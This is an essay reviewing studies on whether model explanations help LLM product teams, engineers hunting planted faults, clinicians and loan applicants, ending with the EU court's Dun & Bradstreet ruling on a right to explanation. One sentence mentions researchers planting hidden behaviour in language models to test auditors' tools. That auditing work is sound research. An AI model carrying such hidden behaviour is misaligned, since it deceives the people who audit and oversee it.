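Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how such teams judge their products. Most used models through APIs, and their products included a tool for transcribing clinical conversations and a legal research service. The researchers identified ten evaluation practices, none of them an explanation method. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the field, and 13 ran automated tests. Twelve began with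 "vibe checks", in which someone tries prompts and judges whether the answers feel right.

These practices can reveal that something is wrong but seldom why. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was hard to act on without knowing what had caused it. Another team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and accepted her criticism, but could not tell from it whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. One participant said it was sometimes easier to redo the whole thing.

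So these teams badly need to know why their products fail, but they need a different kind of explanation from the one Shapley values give a bank's engineer. A bad answer may come from the prompt, the document retrieval step, the settings that control randomness, the model itself, or some combination. Attributing the answer to particular words in the input won't identify a faulty retrieval step. One participant described building a separate set of tests to find out which of six interacting parts was responsible.

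Working through an API also rules out many of the standard explanation methods.

| Method | What it requires | Can a team use it through an ordinary API? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution by altering the input | Inputs and outputs | Yes, with many calls to the model |
| Counterfactual explanation | Inputs and outputs | Yes, with many calls to the model |
| Feature attribution by gradients | Weights | No |
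| Influence functions | Weights and training data | No |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Activations | No |
| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | Only if the supplier provides it |

The remaining methods can take a lot of computation. Suppose a team wants to know which of 20 retrieved passages led its chatbot to give a bad answer. To compute exact Shapley values, it would have to run the model on all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of passages. The team could sample combinations instead, but language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it might have to run each combination more than once.

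Shapley values also require a number to divide among the passages. A lending model outputs one, the default risk, but a chatbot outputs a paragraph, which the team must score first. Thirteen of the 19 participants struggled to define what a good answer was. Similarly, the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had said that the size and complexity of large language models made their usual methods infeasible.

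A team could avoid the restrictions of an API by running an open model on its own machines, which would give it access to the weights, but this isn't always practical. A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that no municipality had hardware that could run a large language model.

This doesn't prove that product teams do without explanations. The interviewers asked about evaluation, and someone who reads a model's chain of thought to fix a prompt might not have mentioned it. Only seven of the 19 interviewees were software engineers or data scientists. Still, the interviews suggest that the 2020 finding should be limited to a narrower group. Bhatt and colleagues wrote about engineers who could inspect the internals of their own models, and an engineer who builds on an API is in some respects closer to an external auditor with black-box access. If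 any engineers regularly use explanations based on a language model's internals, they are more likely to work for the company that trains the model.

### What nobody has measured

The studies described here mostly rely on what people said about explanations. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and only two used controlled experiments. The review required research with human participants, so it could have excluded studies that used only software logs, and its counts don't show whether such studies exist.

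Usage logs would settle several questions that interviews leave open. Organisation A in the 2020 study gave loan officers access to Shapley values, but possibly only after they had made their decisions. Logging when each officer opened an explanation and recorded a decision would show which came first. Logs could also show whether applicants followed a link to the reasons for a refusal, and whether engineers returned to an explanation tool after the first week. Companies could collect this information fairly easily. Several of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues studied already recorded whether users rated an answer thumbs up or thumbs down.

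Counting only how often explanations are opened would still give too much weight to people who see them all day, such as content moderators, so researchers would also have to link each opening to what the reader did next.

Nobody has drawn a representative sample either, and the results seem to depend heavily on how researchers recruit. Dhaini and colleagues approached people with experience of explanation methods, and all 15 participants used SHAP, LIME or something similar. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* selected nine organisations because they published or aggregated news, and none reported using any such method. Bhatt and colleagues drew their main result from people who already had experience with explanations, so their interviews could show who used explanations within an organisation but would miss organisations where nobody did.

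Those who agree to take part may also be unusual. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, 14 of whom agreed to be interviewed, and found a fifteenth through a referral. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed many more organisations, but only in one industry and one country. Of their 118 respondents in 2024, 50 were UK banks.

Most of the evidence comes from North America and Europe. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Dhaini and colleagues included one person each from India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, which is too few to compare regions.

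The imbalance matters because practice seems to depend on local law. European practitioners often told researchers that they had learned about responsible AI through the General Data Protection Regulation, and those in Germany described formal explanation requirements that came partly from regulation. In a country without such rules, companies might explain their models less often, or only to their own engineers. The pattern that Bhatt and colleagues found could be stronger there, but we can't tell from these studies.

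## Do explanations help engineers find faults?

Engineers could be the main users of explanations and still get little from them. One of their main reasons for wanting explanations is to find faults that don't show up in the usual accuracy figures. Researchers can test whether explanations help by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it.

Three faults are especially easy to miss. A spurious correlation may lead a model to recognise cars by the highway behind them, as in an example from Mucsányi and colleagues. A leaked label is a feature that contains the answer, such as the number of debt-collection letters in a model meant to predict default before it happens. A broken feature has wrong values, perhaps because someone filled in missing ages with the average. Engineers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, so both sets contain the fault and the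 model may score well because of it.

### From scores to a suspected fault

Feature attributions give engineers another way to look. For the bank's lending model, the search might go like this:

1. The engineer picks some predictions to explain, usually the model's mistakes. If the model has a leaked label, this is the wrong place to look, because the leak makes its predictions right.
2. She computes a score for each feature. She has to choose a method and decide how it fills in features it treats as unknown, and a different choice can change the ranking.
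3. She looks for anything odd. A leak may appear as one feature with an enormous score, and wrongly filled-in ages as a spike when she plots the score for age against age. But a legitimate predictor can also have an enormous score, and if three columns contain the same leak, they may share the credit so that none stands out.
4. She guesses at the cause. It is easy to invent a reason for a strange chart, so she may talk herself out of a real fault.
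5. She tests the guess, for example by removing the feature and retraining the model. If the test data contain the leak too, measured accuracy falls and the repair looks like a mistake.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate function of each feature, so people can plot each function and read it directly. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complicated model. The researchers built in six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews, and asked a question about each.

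| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

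Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. This average overstates how well the tools worked, because most of the successes came from the last two problems, which a data scientist could spot without reading a chart closely. Across the other four problems, the 11 participants had 44 chances to notice something wrong with the data and did so 11 times.

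Some participants saw a fault and explained it away. One noticed the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded "All's good!" The test was unlikely to expose the fault because it relied on the same data as the model, including the false ages.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made them less confident in the model, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as other participants did and were about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment. Only 5.6% could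 accurately say what the score on a local explanation measured. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Neither study included people working without the tools, so neither could show whether participants would have done better on their own. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in an experiment with 119 practitioners, using the same census data with the false ages and the duplicated education column. Compared with a control group, participants who had ready-made charts from a GAM or SHAP spent about a fifth of the time on the task and gave answers 17% less accurate. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools from Microsoft and Google would encourage more careful thought, but participants who used them still gave inaccurate answers and found that the task took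 more effort.

However, the researchers gave the control group hints with code for measuring overall feature importance and a link to software for explaining single predictions. The experiment therefore mostly compares ready-made charts with charts that participants had to make themselves. It is good evidence that a finished chart can discourage investigation, but weaker evidence that the information in the chart does harm.

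### Faults planted in image models

Other researchers have asked whether explanations reveal a fault at all. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model to distinguish birds from dogs on images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When they showed it backgrounds with no animals, it still gave the matching label 97% of the time. The feature-attribution heatmaps highlighted the background, so they contained the evidence an engineer would need.

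The heatmaps helped much less with finding mislabelled training images. The researchers swapped the labels on a tenth of the images and compared each heatmap with one from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.99, where identical images score 1. Some attribution methods also gave almost the same heatmap after the researchers reset a model's upper layers to their untrained state. An engineer can't use such a heatmap to learn what those layers do.

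Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw the images, predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. The researchers concede that people may have relied on the predictions because they already knew about dogs.

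The fault in that experiment was plainly visible. Finding a fault is harder when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that uses a hospital's tag on knee X-rays to detect arthritis. To create such faults, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

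They confirmed each fault without using an explanation. They took images that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the tag or other signal, and measured:

spurious score = share of those images that the model now assigns to the affected class

They called a model defective if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

When the X-ray included the tag, heatmaps from the defective model usually highlighted it, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could find support for her suspicion. But heatmaps from the normal model often highlighted the tag too, even though that model didn't rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

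On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave different heatmaps for the defective and normal models, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.39. An engineer couldn't use this difference to detect the fault, because she has only the defective model and no normal one to compare it with. The heatmaps also can't highlight the tag, because these images don't contain it.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants who saw only predictions gave the defective model a median rating of 4 out of 5 for deployment. The median was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation when participants had not been warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only the group using TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user specifies, gave a lower median rating, 2.

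Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since with two of the three methods the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the defective one. But a rating of 3 does not amount to rejecting the model, and the ratings were noisy. People who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the defective model higher than the normal one.

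*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) directly challenges *Post hoc Explanations*. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations. Even if they can, an engineer using them still has to notice the fault.

### When methods disagree

Engineers often use several methods to try to guard against a bad explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees worried most when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.

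Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in the top *k* of both A and B) / *k*

The researchers compared six explanation methods on several models and datasets. For COMPAS, a dataset with seven features describing criminal defendants, they measured what share of the top five features each pair of methods had in common. Any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so this share could not fall below 0.6, and random choices would average about 0.71. A high share is therefore little evidence that the methods agree. Comparing the order of the features is more informative. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

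Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. Suppose the bank's model treats all debts above $20,000 alike. For an applicant who owes $50,000, the gradient for debt is zero, since a small change in the debt would not affect the prediction. The Shapley value could still be large, since the prediction would be very different if the debt were left out of the model's input. Both scores are correct, so the engineer has to decide whether she is interested in the effect of a small change in the debt or the effect of leaving it out.

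Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. When one of two conflicting explanations came from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, they picked it two-thirds of the time.

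One of the data scientists interviewed earlier described two explanations of a loan refusal. In one, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against it. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. An engineer who keeps whichever explanation seems more sensible will tend to conclude that the model is sensible.

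### How people check explanations

The 2026 survey in *Position* suggests that checking is still haphazard. Of its 43 respondents, 34 had used methods that explain a model after training, and the other nine had used only models simple enough to interpret directly.

| How they checked that explanations were correct | 34 users of explanation methods | All 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 46.5% |
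| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% | 27.9% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Did not check and were unsure | 8.8% | 7.0% |

The most common check is poor at finding faults, for the same reason that organisation A's preference for intuitive explanations was risky. Among the 34 users, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Just over half had chosen their method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. Even so, 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The survey is only a rough guide to engineers in companies, since two-thirds of the 43 respondents were academics and about a fifth worked in industry.

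*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking whether SHAP suits a dataset by training a GAM on the same data as the model. If the GAM is about as accurate as the model, engineers can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. If it is much less accurate, the model probably depends on combinations of features that SHAP's single score for each feature can't describe. In the earlier lending example, the single Shapley value for debt doesn't show that debt raised the predicted risk more when income was known than when it was not. According to *InstaSHAP*, the gap in accuracy is extremely large for practical image and language tasks, so the test gives little support for using SHAP there.

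The 2020 census models were about equally accurate, at 0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for the model that SHAP explained. So SHAP was probably describing its model fairly well, yet the data scientists still missed most of the faults in the data. A more faithful explanation would not have helped the participant who saw the spike at age 38 and decided that it made sense.

### False leads and missed faults

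An engineer can use an explanation without believing it, by treating it as a source of hypotheses to test. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, she can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change. If a column in a bank's data seems to leak the outcome, she can find out when the bank fills it in, then retrain the model without it. Even if each test takes an hour and only one lead in ten is real, spending about ten hours to find a serious fault before launch is worthwhile.

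This deals well with false leads but doesn't help with missed faults, because an engineer won't test for a tag that no explanation has led her to suspect. It also works only if she runs the tests, and the 2024 experiment suggests that a convincing chart makes people less likely to investigate. It is therefore safer to use explanations alongside other tests than in place of them.

Engineers can also test the explanation method itself. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known spurious correlation in a model and used tests of faithfulness to choose a method for debugging it. An engineer worried about hospital tags could plant a similar correlation in a spare copy of the model and see whether her colleagues find it. Researchers have since planted hidden behaviour in language models to test auditors' tools.

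Few other consumers can follow up a doubtful explanation in this way. *Position* notes that a domain expert may want to change a model's behaviour but lack the authority to retrain it. A loan officer who suspects a Shapley value is misleading can override the model for one applicant, but usually can't find out whether the suspicion was right. An external auditor with black-box access can try altered inputs but can't retrain the model to confirm the cause. The applicant normally can't do either, so if the bank gives her a wrong explanation, she may spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

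## Do explanations help professionals who act on a model's output?

Doctors, loan officers, content moderators and caseworkers can reject a model's output in a particular case, and explanations are meant to help them do so at the right times. For example, if an explanation shows that a model predicted pneumonia because of a shadow on the lung, a doctor can look at the shadow and agree, but if the prediction was based on low bone density, she can see that the reason is irrelevant and trust her own judgement.

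Two things can go wrong. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and disuse, or under-reliance, means ignoring it when it is right. An explanation that makes people readier to follow every output will reduce disuse but increase over-reliance. Its overall effect is:

change in accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *R* is the change in the professional's accuracy in those cases, and *W* is the change when the model is wrong. If explanations work as hoped, *W* should be positive. A merely persuasive explanation makes *W* negative but can still raise average accuracy if the model is usually right.

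Professionals can also lose accuracy by relying on a model too little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Working alone, the clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's predictions reduced this error to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which compared parts of each image with training images, reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could easily be due to chance. The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

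Individual clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages don't show. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, and everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the changes.

### When the model is wrong

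*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured *R* and *W* separately. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images from a wider range of skin diseases.

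The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI assistance. All four included the model's prediction and confidence, and three added an explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale from the language model GPT-4V. The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

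| Assistance | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on ten of every 12 images, so the net gain was (10/12) × 4.8 − (2/12) × 6.5, or about 2.9 points. If the two effects stayed the same, the rationale would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 58% of the time, even though it made people worse at catching the AI's errors. Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm over a mole.

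GPT-4V was probably bound to mislead people in some of these cases, because it was explaining a diagnosis that another model had already made. When that model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry as a reason for the diagnosis. Such explanations can't give much warning that a diagnosis is wrong.

The physicians reacted differently. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance added 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written rationale, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to it. But their accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much, and a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score.

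A comparison with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task gives better evidence that expertise helps. The students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as evidence. The written rationales did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

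Explanations might help more if they made it clear when a model relied on a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a *JAMA* study of hospital clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Some models were deliberately biased, and their explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports.

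Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The clinicians had the information they needed to reject the biased advice but mostly didn't use it. With an unbiased model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The study is the most direct evidence against the hope that explanations help professionals reject bad advice, though the clinicians were answering a survey about written cases and could not examine a patient.

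Nagendran and colleagues came closer to real practice in their eye-tracking study of 19 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a chart, then chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw the AI's advice and explanations and could change the doses. The final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. The doctors mostly avoided the dangerous doses, but they paid hardly any more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

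The experiment couldn't establish that the explanations were useless, although that result seems to suggest it. The researchers used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them closely would hardly have helped doctors tell the two apart. They also made the unsafe advice deliberately extreme, and had no group that saw advice without explanations. The study is better evidence that doctors can spot a clearly wrong dose on their own.

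### Where explanations improved accuracy

The wider medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured their effect on it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

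Some of the positive results come from specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that dermatologists' accuracy, measured with equal weight for each diagnosis, was 2.8 percentage points higher with AI and explanations than with AI alone. By contrast, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans in which adding heatmaps to AI predictions gave no statistically significant improvement. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% with the heatmaps as well.

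Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a larger gain in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI output or one of three kinds from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

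Spitzer and colleagues say the chain of thought helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong, but their figures don't show that it helped more than the plain diagnosis did. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with a chain of thought. Without one, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the little explanation it included was correct. They made this mistake far more often when GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses, following the first one in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong.

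GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it wrote a chain of thought (80%) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), so part of the 7.2-point advantage may simply reflect better advice. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. It was no longer significant when they compared only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but this excluded some of the cases in which AI could have made the most difference.

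### A risk score without reasons

Some evidence from real decisions comes from child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, caseworkers have minutes to decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its staff a model that turns hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five caseworkers read each report aloud. For families in the treatment group, they could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They knew what kind of information the model used, but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where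 they could see it.

Children in the treatment group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, so the improvement apparently came from choosing different families to investigate. They also did not follow the score mechanically.

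The caseworkers may have managed without explanations because they knew what the model left out. The score reflected a family's history, mostly its past contact with child protection, while only the team had the new allegation. Managers had trained the caseworkers with examples in which the score and the allegation suggested different decisions. A clear allegation of sexual abuse must be investigated whatever the score, even if the child has no record. When the teams had the score, their notes focused more on changes in the family's circumstances, perhaps because piecing together its history took less effort.

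The trial shows that a score without an explanation can improve consequential decisions. No group received both a score and an explanation, so we can't tell whether an explanation would have improved the decisions further or made the teams defer more to the score. The trial also tested only one tool in one county, where a group discussed every case. A loan officer or content moderator working alone may be less likely to question a score.

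### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Professionals might trust a model less when they see two conflicting explanations of its output. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They saw a prototype that warned of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and showed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods identified the right sign but ranked it differently.

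The disagreement didn't greatly worry the participants, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider the explanation alongside everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and find out what was wrong with the patient.

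That is a sensible reaction to an alert, since a nurse can go and check the patient. A loan officer can't check in the same way, and a wrong reason might end up in the applicant's file. But the alerts in both scenarios were correct, so the interviews don't show whether conflicting explanations would help staff recognise a false alarm. The participants were also judging a kind of AI-based tool that none of them had used.

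### Time, workflow and responsibility

Seven of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A junior doctor said people use the tools that "require the least amount of effort". Chains of thought add a lot of reading. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain output. At 240 words a minute, a radiologist who reviewed 100 scans a day would spend more than 50 minutes of it reading the extra text. Visual explanations can be quicker. The clinicians estimating fetal age took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

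Professionals also need to see the explanation at the right point in their work. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When physicians saw the AI's answer first with a written rationale, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information. The recommendation is a reasonable precaution, but following it means a busy doctor has to do the work twice.

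Explanations don't settle who is responsible for a decision either. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians for *Clinicians' Voice*, and some worried about taking responsibility for decisions made with AI even if they trusted it. One of the Australian doctors expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" in disagreements between clinical teams, because colleagues would trust data over someone's intuition.

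Employers can add to the pressure to follow a model. Allegheny County's guidelines, for example, strongly encourage caseworkers to investigate the highest-scoring cases. If staff must justify overriding a model but not following it, following it is safer for them, and they can cite a plausible explanation if the decision turns out badly. Human review is then a weak safeguard, even if the reviewer reads every explanation.

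### Validated accuracy or explanations?

There is a good case for funding tests of a model before funding explanations. Most of the improvement among the neurosurgeons and the clinicians estimating fetal age came from the prediction, and Xu's physicians did at least as well without an explanation. The Australian participants said their trust would depend heavily on evidence that the tool worked and on their own experience of its results. One doctor wanted proof from a hospital like their own that the system was always better than the clinicians.

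A model can be fragile even when its accuracy figures are good. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) discusses a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The model might score well in testing and then fail at a hospital where priests visit more or fewer patients. A clinician who saw the list of important features would recognise the problem. But someone can make that check once, before the hospital adopts the model, so it is a weak reason to show every doctor an explanation for every patient.

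Professionals have more reason to use explanations in unfamiliar or disputed cases. Six of the Australian participants said the need for explanations depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites earlier research in which explanations helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff, but could also reinforce a mistaken belief. The people who want explanations most may be the least able to reject bad ones. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which explanations of uncertain AI advice helped experts but not non-experts.

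A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide when a professional disagrees with it. Suppose a doctor and a model answer the same yes-or-no question, with accuracies *d* and *m*, and make their errors independently. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is:

*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *m*)]

If the model and the doctor are each right 80% of the time, the model is right in 50% of their disagreements, so their track records don't help her choose. If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, the model is right in 79% of their disagreements, and she should usually defer to it unless she has specific evidence against it. Explanations can therefore help most when the two are about equally accurate.

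To help a doctor, an explanation has to give her something she can check. The card that Han and colleagues tested with chest X-rays named a region and the signs to look for, whereas GPT-4V's rationales for skin diagnoses often cited features that were unclear in the image. Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Their experiments did not test this.

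## Do people affected by a decision use its explanation?

Unlike a loan officer, a loan applicant can't override a model's output when she distrusts it. How she can use an explanation depends on her legal rights and on whether anyone at the bank will look at her case again.

### What the law entitles people to

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars long disagreed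 over whether that amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions such a right only in its recitals, the introductory text that courts use to interpret it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the disagreement with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused a woman the contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

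In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The firm had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused on the ground that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more since the ruling.

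CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the information the firm had given her suggested her credit was very good, even though the operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. The firm had apparently explained something other than the assessment the operator used.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

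In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm must explain what data about CK it used in the assessment and how it actually reached the result, in terms she can follow. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can therefore no longer apply its rule that firms can generally refuse such requests to protect trade secrets.

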